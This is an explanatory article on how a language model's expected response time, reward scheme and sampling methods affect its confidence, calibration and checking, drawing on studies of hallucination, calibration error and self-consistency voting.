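# How expected response time shapes a language model's confidence and checking

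## What response time, confidence and checking mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do coding assistants. Response time is how long a user waits for an answer, which can range from under a second for a one-line reply to hours for a programming job that the model does on its own. Developers train and sell models with particular response times in mind, and this could affect how reliable the models are. A model trained to reply at once might learn to assert things that it could have checked. A model with more time might become more confident without becoming more correct, or the reverse.

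### Tokens and waiting time

Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two phases. First the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces one token. Then it generates the rest one at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until it produces a special token that ends the text.

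McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, put the resulting wait into a formula:

wait = (ax² + bx + c) + y(d + eB + fBx)

Here x is the number of tokens in the prompt, y the number in the reply, and B the number of requests that the hardware handles together. The letters a to f are constants for a given kind of chip. The first bracket is the time to process the prompt, and the rest is y times the time to generate one output token. So if the prompt, hardware and load are fixed, the wait grows linearly with the length of the reply. The formula fitted latency data for two generations of Nvidia chips almost exactly, over prompts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

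Ordinary chat replies are short enough that response time doesn't matter much. In a 2024 record of conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Agrawal and colleagues reproduce, the median reply had 41 tokens. A large commercial model normally generates about 60 tokens a second, so a reply of that length takes less than a second, and people read only about 6 tokens a second. The long waits come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. This wait is usually measured as the time to first answer token. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, includes reasoning time in this measure, as its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains. In late 2026, it measured a wait of about 3 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the lowest effort setting and about 200 seconds at the highest.

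The model apparently does not run more slowly at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also has five effort levels, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists output speeds between 55 and 69 tokens a second across them, with the highest level the fastest. The extra waiting therefore has to come from extra tokens. Token count and speed also give an estimate of how long a whole job takes. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, working on simulated office projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted about 139,000 output tokens per task at 91 tokens a second. Writing those tokens takes about 25 minutes and running tools takes another 3, for an estimated total of about 28.5 minutes.

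The link between waiting and tokens has exceptions. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) points out that models using diffusion or similar methods do not generate text one token after another. A provider can also shorten the wait through hardware without changing the text. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, for example, runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual tokens per second. The procedure that generates tokens has no clock, so a shorter wait does not change anything the model reads unless someone writes the time into the prompt. If expected response time changes an answer, it must do so through the number of tokens, training, or what the prompt says about time.

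### What a longer answer can hold

Every token comes from one pass through the model's full stack of layers, so a model that needs more computation for a question has to get it by writing more tokens. Writing more also makes room for checking, which means any step that tests an answer before the model gives it, such as recalculating, trying another method, looking something up or running a test. Checking needs a draft to test and room afterwards to act on the result, so a model that starts with its final answer has no draft to check.

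The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares two models' answers to a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" first and then argued that it fitted each clue, even though sugar is white. A reasoning model started with the clues, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on coffee. Both replies ran to many lines, but only the reasoning model worked through the clues while it could still change its answer. The other model's explanation only defended an answer it had already given. A longer response therefore makes checking possible but does not guarantee it. The same report notes that reasoning models also produce chains of thought that are irrelevant, repetitive or lead nowhere.

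Checking can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) stopped an open reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, at successive points in its reasoning and made it give an answer and a confidence each time. The answer was always "Cleisthenes", which was correct. The model's confidence rose when it confirmed a detail about him, fell when it raised Pericles as an alternative, and rose again once it had rejected Pericles. In this example, a user would get the same answer from a short chain of reasoning as from a long one, but could see a different confidence.

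### Three measures of confidence

Researchers get at a model's confidence in three main ways, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts into probability-based, consistency-based and verbalized.

Token probability measures confidence using probabilities the model already computes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researcher combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, often as a geometric mean. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, which is 0.6. Most commercial products do not show users these probabilities.

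Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks: "90%", or "almost certain". It costs a few tokens and works with any model.

Agreement across samples is measured by asking a model the same question several times and counting how many replies give the same answer. If seven out of ten replies name the same city, the confidence is 0.7. This requires computing several answers, so measuring confidence this way itself takes time. Self-consistency uses the same method to choose an answer, returning the most frequent one. An answer can be wrong even when every reply agrees, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

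These three measure different things. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. They tested five open models on four question sets, giving 20 combinations. After the bare question, token probability averaged 0.149 and was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20. After a prompt that asked for a guess and a probability, it averaged 0.732 for the same answers and was above accuracy in all 20. The ranking of the answers changed too. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than chance. Changing the prompt raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702 because the stated confidence was fixed. This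 matters for comparing fast and slow answers, because a chain of reasoning is also text before the answer. Token probabilities measured after a long chain and after no chain are therefore probably not comparable.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated confidence is just token probability put into words. They examined the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B as it rated its confidence without any reasoning. They found a confidence signal at the position directly after the answer, before the model writes its rating. When they copied the activity just after the answer from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also accounted for much variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain.

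Their result indicates that some evaluation of the answer happens even in a very short reply. In Gemma, the evaluation signal forms from the answer's own tokens, so it comes too late to change the answer but in time for the model to add "I am not sure". A model can therefore report a sensible confidence without doing any separate checks, at least in principle.

### Calibration and overconfidence

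Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains it with a weather forecast: over all the days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 70% of them. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

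ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. All the answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The model is overconfident, meaning its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low. If the example included another 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 80 were right, each bin would be off by 0.20 and the ECE would still be 0.20. But average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, so the model would not be overconfident over the whole set, even though it would be overconfident on half of the questions and underconfident on the other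 half.

A model can be well calibrated and still get most answers wrong. If it gets 20 questions right out of 100 and gives every answer 20% confidence, its ECE is zero. Pavlovic gives the example of a picture classifier that labels everything "cat" with 0.7 confidence. On a set of ten pictures with seven cats, its ECE is also zero, but it never identifies a dog. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the general case, in which replacing every confidence with the model's average accuracy brings the ECE to zero but removes any information about which answers to doubt. Careful studies therefore report AUROC next to ECE, or the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

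The opposite case, a model that is accurate but overconfident, is easier to miss. A model that claims 99% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 92 right has an ECE of only 0.07, but it makes eight errors where its confidence implies one. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model that is always highly confident can get a deceptively low ECE on easy questions. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that high accuracy often masks overconfidence.

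This masking can mislead studies of response time. Suppose the model with 70 right answers at 90% confidence reasons for longer and now gets 88 right, still putting 90% on every answer. Its ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.02, and a study could report that thinking longer improves calibration. But the model's confidence is unchanged, including on the 12 answers that are still wrong. Testing whether time changes confidence requires measuring confidence directly, especially on wrong answers.

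The number of bins is a smaller worry. It can change the result a lot in a toy example with nine pictures, but in Kim and Kang's data, with 734 to 1,155 questions in each combination, other ways of estimating ECE changed the difference between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027, compared with 0.287 for changing the prompt.

### Three routes from expected time to the answer

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples and picks up most of its general knowledge. Post-training then adapts it to a use, such as answering questions politely. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an automatic procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that tests whether the result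 is correct.

In training, expected response time can affect the model through the reward. A developer who wants quick replies can subtract a penalty that grows with the number of tokens. Or the reward may depend only on a single final answer, in which case a lucky guess gets the same reward as a checked result. Either kind of reward changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the change remains even when the user is in no hurry.

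A setting chosen when the model is used does not change its weights. It may be a thinking budget, which is a limit or target for the number of reasoning tokens, or an effort setting from low to high, which several products now offer. A hard limit can stop a check halfway through. An effort setting is less strict, and in some models it also controls how much the model acts and checks outside its chain of reasoning.

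A prompt can also express time pressure without reducing the model's token budget, as when a user writes "quickly, I have a meeting in two minutes." If the model checks less after reading this, it does so because it learned how people respond to such sentences, or what its raters liked.

In practice the routes overlap. A model responds sensibly to a low effort setting largely because its developer trained it to, and training for short answers may make it more sensitive to a hurried user. But the remedies differ. The user can raise the effort setting if that is the source of the problem, but doing so may not help if the source is the reward used in training.

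### Claims that an experiment could test

The hypothesis that fast training teaches a model to assert instead of check combines several claims, each of which could be true without the others.

The first part is that, after training that rewards short answers, a model checks its answers less often than before on questions of the same difficulty. Researchers can measure checking by counting recalculations and alternatives in the chain of reasoning, or searches and test runs in the log of an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps). Shorter output alone is weak evidence of less checking, because a model can also shorten its output by cutting repetition.

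Whether the model then *asserts* its answer depends on its stated confidence. Suppose the model stops checking and its accuracy falls from 85% to 70%. If its stated confidence also falls from 85% to 70%, it has become worse at the task but has not misled anyone. The hypothesis holds only if confidence falls by less than accuracy, or not at all. Gemma's signal after the answer is a reason to think that confidence might or might not fall as far as accuracy.

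Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know", should be measured separately from stated confidence. A model may honestly report 30% confidence in an answer when asked for a number, but give the same answer without expressing any doubt when nobody asks. A useful measure compares how often the model abstains on questions it would get wrong with how often it abstains on questions it would get right. The total number of refusals is a poor guide because a model that declines every question would make no false claims but would also be useless.

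Saying that training "teaches" a model to skip checking implies that the habit should persist even when the model has plenty of room. If the model goes back to checking as soon as it has a larger budget, the short budget caused the skipping, and training taught it no lasting habit.

Comparing a fast model with a slow one cannot by itself show how response time affects confidence and checking, because two such models rarely differ only in time. The fast model is often smaller, and it may have learned by distillation, which means imitating the outputs of a larger model. It could then have copied a confident tone from the larger model without any pressure for speed. The slow model has usually had more reinforcement learning, on different problems and with a different reward. If it turns out better calibrated, any of these differences could be the reason.

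Most of the pairs that Yoon and colleagues compare are separately trained models that share a base. One pair is a single model, Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode on and off. The user can switch the mode off by placing an empty block of reasoning at the start of the reply. Size and weights are the same in both modes, so a difference between them is good evidence about the effect of the setting. It provides very little evidence about the effect of training for speed, because both modes had the same training.

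To isolate the effect of training, a researcher could train two copies of one model on the same questions with the same reward for correct answers, adding a length penalty for only one copy. Both copies would then answer new questions under the same prompt and the same generous budget. If the penalised copy still checked less and was more confident in its wrong answers, the penalty would be the natural explanation.

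## Training on single answers marked right or wrong

The simplest reward for reinforcement learning is 1 point if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. Most training for reasoning in mathematics and programming uses this kind of reward, and most benchmarks score models the same way. The model gives one reply to one prompt and cannot correct it in a later turn. The reward does not depend on response time, even though this setup looks like training for quick assertion. A model earns the same point whether it writes ten tokens before the answer or ten thousand.

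### Why a guess never loses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring encourages models to guess, as an exam without negative marking encourages students to. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns an expected score of p, while writing "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is guessing a stranger's birthday with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. More generally, they state that if a grader gives only 0 or 1, and always gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer key.

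A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With k = 20, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Kalai and colleagues express the same rule by starting with a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, so a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points. They want benchmark designers to state the threshold and penalty in the instructions for every question, so that the model can decide whether to answer based on them.

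Of ten popular benchmarks examined at the time, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's code repairs a real program. The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades replies on a ten-point scale. Even there, an admission of ignorance may score below an answer that contains some invented facts.

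OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below give each model's score per 100 questions, first with no penalty for errors and then with one point off for each error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
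| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two percentage points, but any penalty larger than about 0.04 points per error puts the other model ahead. Both are reasoning models, so o4-mini had time to think, yet it still answered nearly every question and got three quarters of them wrong.

The argument describes an incentive but does not include a training experiment. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, its term for plausible but false statements. Evaluations affect models indirectly, through developers who choose training methods with benchmark scores in mind. Many of the errors also originate in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model, which has had only pre-training, should get at least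 about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to decline those questions, but right-or-wrong marking does not reward it for doing so.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the token probability of each option, A to D. For the base model, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were right, but after post-training they matched much less closely. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice questions from a separate collection of exams, so the worse calibration probably did not come from lost knowledge. OpenAI also said that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong and did not take care to double-check its work when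 a mistake was likely.

GPT-4's post-training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that raters prefer rather than answers that match a key, so this change doesn't prove the incentive argument. The measured confidence was the probability of a single letter, so both versions answered in the same number of tokens, and speed can't explain the change either.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) later extended the result from single letters to open answers. It measured a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed, using another model to group replies with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Across four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained versions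 were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

Their explanation starts from the pre-training objective, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that follows. Suppose that on some kind of question, a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. It could reduce its penalty by moving some probability to other answers, and pre-training usually makes improvements this simple. A reward for pleasing a rater or matching an answer key lacks this correction, so a model can become less calibrated without losing reward.

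In the same experiments, base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering, so the shortest replies were the best calibrated on this measure. This fits poorly with the idea that quick answers cause overconfidence, although nobody had trained these models to be fast. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted the result. In their theory, a model can be calibrated in this way only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which is hard for a problem it has yet to work through.

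### Rewards that score confidence

A more direct test of the marking scheme is to change the reward and leave the rest of the training alone. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two different paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. Some questions therefore gave the model good reason for doubt. One copy of the model got an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The other also had to state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward was

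reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right. If the model claims 100% confidence, it gets 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.4. If it claims 30%, it averages 0.09.

A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right scores p² on average. This grows with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. That result depends on the scoring formula. With a logarithmic penalty, a model can score higher by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence than by honestly attempting a hard question.

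The results below compare the two copies with the untrained model, on HotpotQA and on six datasets that played no part in the training.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Confidence scored too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

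Right-or-wrong training probably raised the model's stated confidence by a similar amount on HotpotQA and on the other datasets, although ECE fell on HotpotQA and rose elsewhere. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its accuracy and its ECE add up to its average confidence. On both HotpotQA and the other datasets, that sum is about 93% for the base model and about 100% for the copy trained on right-or-wrong marks. An AUROC of 0.50 fits this, because a model that always states 100% confidence cannot rank its answers. ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points, which is the masking effect described in the previous section.

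Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, found a milder effect with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Right-or-wrong training raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 59.0% to 70.5%. A smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.223. Adding this error to the accuracy gives an average confidence of about 92% before training and 93% after, so the gap narrowed because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. AUROC improved from 0.787 to 0.877. Right-or-wrong training therefore does not always inflate confidence, but in both experiments confidence was too high from the start and training did not lower it.

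Adding a reward for calibrated confidence reduced the calibration error on the same contest to 0.032, with accuracy at 75.5%. Some of the benefit carried over to SimpleQA, a very different task, where the model trained only on mathematics had a calibration error of 0.459, compared with 0.821 for the original. Despite this large improvement, the trained model was still badly overconfident. Its confidence averaged roughly 50%, but both models answered only about 6% of the questions correctly.

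Wu and colleagues first tried the penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend. For each training question, they drew a random threshold t, stated it in the prompt and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This didn't work. The model declined to answer about as often at one threshold as at another, and it declined too often when t was zero and wrong answers lost no points. This was a preliminary run of 60 training steps on a small model, so a longer run might have worked better. Still, a reward can be correct in theory and fail to teach the behaviour. The method that worked had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all possible thresholds. If every threshold is equally likely and the points are rescaled to stay within fixed bounds, this average is the same formula that Damani and colleagues used.

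Both groups also found that ordinary training leaves usable information about which answers are doubtful. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge the answers of the copy trained on right-or-wrong marks, and the second model's confidence had an ECE of only 0.07 on HotpotQA. Wu and colleagues used the critic, a network that predicts the reward and that developers normally discard after training. Its predictions had a calibration error of 0.070 on the 2024 AIME and added no tokens to the reply. The main model could probably have learned to report something similar, but training did not reward it for doing so.

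The confidence-trained model in Damani and colleagues' experiment also writes a short analysis of its own uncertainty, which they suggest may help the skill carry over to new datasets. If so, part of the gain comes from the extra tokens and not from the reward alone.

### Repeating a failed answer

Training on single replies might also affect what a model does after it has been wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, gave models problems and responded to each wrong answer with a request to try again. They counted "effective answers", meaning answers that the model had not already given in an earlier turn. First they compared publicly released models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning:

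| Model size | Training method | Effective answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

They also trained their own model on single replies. On about 70% of the problems it failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

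Their explanation is that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model draws each answer from a fixed distribution q, the chance that two draws agree is the sum of q(y)² over all answers y. Two draws agree 25% of the time if the model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, and 82% of the time if it puts 90% on one answer and 10% on another. This assumes that feedback doesn't change q, which is apparently only a slight simplification for the models that gave the same answer five times. A model whose probability is concentrated on a few answers would also look almost certain to anyone who measured its confidence by agreement across samples, even on questions it gets wrong.

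The before-and-after comparison shows how these training runs changed the models, but not whether the single turn caused the change, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability anyway. To test the effect of allowing more turns, Liu and colleagues trained copies of the same models on the same mathematics problems, allowing some copies one attempt and others up to five, with "try again" after each failure. They then gave every copy five attempts at new problems. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 52.3% without training, 79.7% after single-turn training and 88.5% after multi-turn training. The other four models also did worst without training and best after multi-turn training.

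This is causal evidence that practice with second attempts makes models better at them. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of practice, because the multi-turn method also gives less reward for later successes and deducts points for repeated answers. Single-turn training reduced the variety of the models' answers, but it still made them far better at solving problems within five attempts than no training at all.

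### Answering before the question is complete

Models can also answer too early in conversations, because users often leave out details at first. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60, which takes 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and can mention the melting last. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say 3 hours, and then have to abandon that answer.

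Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 39% lower with split instructions than with complete ones. When the same pieces arrived as a list in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording explains very little of the drop. In this controlled experiment, the models and tasks stayed the same, and spreading the information over several turns caused the loss. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others, although their responses were a third longer.

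The finding about early answers is only a correlation, because nobody assigned models to answer early or late. Laban and Hayashi sorted the programming and mathematics conversations by when the model first proposed a full solution. Conversations where this happened in the first fifth averaged 30.9, against 64.4 where it happened in the last fifth. Some problems may be harder to solve and also more likely to lead a model to answer early, and pooling programming with mathematics could add to the difference.

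A smaller experiment makes it more plausible that early answers cause some of the harm. When the researchers added a last message that restated every piece of the instruction, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. With the same pieces in a fresh conversation, it scored 90.9, so something in the earlier turns was still lowering its score after it had all the information. Its own earlier answers are an obvious candidate, though the longer and messier conversation could be enough to explain the gap. The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show whether their training made them answer early.

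In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that training could discourage clarifying questions because annotators normally see only the conversation so far when they compare replies. A clarifying question then looks incomplete next to a full answer, because its benefit comes a turn later. To test a remedy, they simulated the user's response to each clarifying question, let the model answer, and preferred whichever first reply led to the answers that different users wanted. A direct answer won any tie, so that the model would not learn to ask needless questions.

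The experiment used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. Answers were scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the wanted ones. Llama 2 scored 28.3 with labels from an existing reward model that rates single turns, and 32.8 with labels that took the next turn into account. Llama 3 went from 30.9 to 36.5, and Gemma from 29.5 to 33.9. Some of the gain may come from the fact that the second set of labels was made using the correct answers for this task, while the reward model was trained on general chat preferences.

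These versions asked a question every time, which would irritate most users. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering. It scored 24.3 and took 1.56 turns on average, while a version that always answered at once scored 21.1.

### Speed, the single turn or the marking

The evidence is strongest for the marking scheme. When Damani and colleagues and Wu and colleagues rewarded calibrated confidence, overconfidence fell sharply and accuracy barely dropped. The models still gave one reply to one prompt, so a single-turn format is compatible with sensible confidence. Right-or-wrong marking did not create the overconfidence, however. Before any reinforcement learning on the questions in Damani and colleagues' experiment, the base model's stated confidence was about 93%, but only 40% of its answers were correct. The marking did not fix this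 overconfidence and, in that case, made it somewhat worse.

Training on single turns better explains what models do after their first answer. Models that practised with second attempts used them better, and models whose training labels took account of the next turn asked more useful questions. In both studies, though, the researchers changed the reward as well as the number of turns, and they did not measure stated confidence.

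Speed is the explanation with the least support. None of these experiments varied how many tokens a model could use for each answer, so none can directly show an effect of response time. There is also reason to doubt that pressure for speed would by itself make a model assert answers, because "I don't know" is one of the shortest replies it can give and a clarifying question is usually shorter than a full solution. A reward for brevity alone would favour both over a long confident answer. Right-or-wrong marking discourages both by giving them no points. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, since a small model that knows no Māori can say so without working out an answer.

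Extra time can still prevent a false assertion by letting the model correct its answer, even if it expresses no doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The slower reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

Right-or-wrong marking rewards checking that makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose a model's first idea has a 60% chance of being right and a recalculation would raise this to 75%. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, the check adds 0.15 points on average. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the check adds 0.30. So the usual reward encourages a model to check when it has room to, and then to assert its answer whatever doubt remains. Under that reward, the model scores higher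 by skipping the check only if checking lowers the reward in some other way, such as through a length penalty of more than 0.15 points for the extra tokens.

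## Asking the same question many times: self-consistency and best-of-n

A program can often get a better answer from a model by asking it the same question several times. The replies differ because the model normally draws each token at random, according to its probabilities. Self-consistency chooses the most common answer among the replies, while best-of-n chooses the reply that a scorer rates highest. Whoever uses the model decides whether to apply these methods, and neither changes the model's weights.

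Extra samples require more computation but, unlike a longer chain of reasoning, don't have to add much time. A provider can generate 20 replies in parallel, so the user waits about as long as the slowest one takes.

### Voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. First, the prompt includes a few worked examples so that the model reasons before it answers. Second, the model writes several replies using random sampling, instead of writing a single reply by choosing the most probable token at each step. Third, a program returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

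In one of their problems, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. When it always chose the most probable next token, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled reply, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Agreement between different calculations is some evidence that the answer is right.

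With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which give most of the gain.

Some simple arithmetic shows when voting works. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of five is right if at least three samples are:

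10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If a model answers a question five times independently, the majority is right 68% of the time when each sample has a 60% chance of being correct, and 32% of the time when each has a 40% chance. With 41 samples, these figures become about 90% and 10%. Voting therefore strengthens whatever answer the model favours, whether or not it is correct.

Majority voting can leave overall accuracy unchanged. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of being right on half of its two-option questions and a 20% chance on the other half. It gets 50% right without voting. A vote of five changes the chances to 94% and 6%, which still average 50%.

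Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. If the right answer has a 40% chance and six different wrong ones have 10% each, a vote over many samples will almost always choose the right one. Wang and colleagues expected arithmetic mistakes to scatter this way, and the large gain on GSM8K suggests they often do.

### Scoring the replies

The best-known early version of best-of-n is older than self-consistency. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to write solutions to GSM8K problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled them by whether the final answer was correct. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict those labels. On a new problem, the first model writes 100 solutions and the program returns the one the verifier scores highest.

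A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so the method improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in size. But computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so generating 100 solutions with the small model takes over three times as much computation as generating one of similar length with the large model, not counting the verifier's scoring.

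Performance improved up to about 400 samples and then fell, probably because a larger search is more likely to find a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. The verifier's training data also counted solutions as correct when they reached the right number through bad reasoning. Even a verifier much smaller than the model it judged worked well, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that verifiers often rely on rough signs of correctness instead of checking the reasoning.

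Cobbe and colleagues also found that as the 6-billion-parameter model made more passes over the same problems, its single guesses kept improving, but its chance of finding a right answer within 100 guesses fell sharply after the first few passes. They explain that the model became overconfident and its samples covered fewer possible solutions. This resembles the repeated wrong answers that Liu and colleagues found after reinforcement learning, but this model was only imitating written solutions, so neither a right-or-wrong reward nor pressure for speed can have caused the loss of variety.

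More recent research combines sampling with a model's stated or internal confidence. Wu and colleagues describe 2025 work that gives confident replies more weight in the vote, or filters out weak chains of reasoning to save computation. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated samples to estimate which of a reasoning model's answers are likely to be wrong.

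### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Suppose each sample has only a 10% chance of being right. The chance that 20 independent samples include at least one right answer is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

On average, only two of the 20 answers will be right, so a vote will fail if some wrong answer is more common. In that case, a person or an automated checker has to pick out the right answer.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how large this gap can become. On 128 problems from MATH, a set harder than GSM8K, they measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct's "coverage", the share of problems with at least one right sample. It rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried to pick out the right answers by voting, by taking the reply a reward model scored highest, and by weighting votes with those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement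 from any method was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

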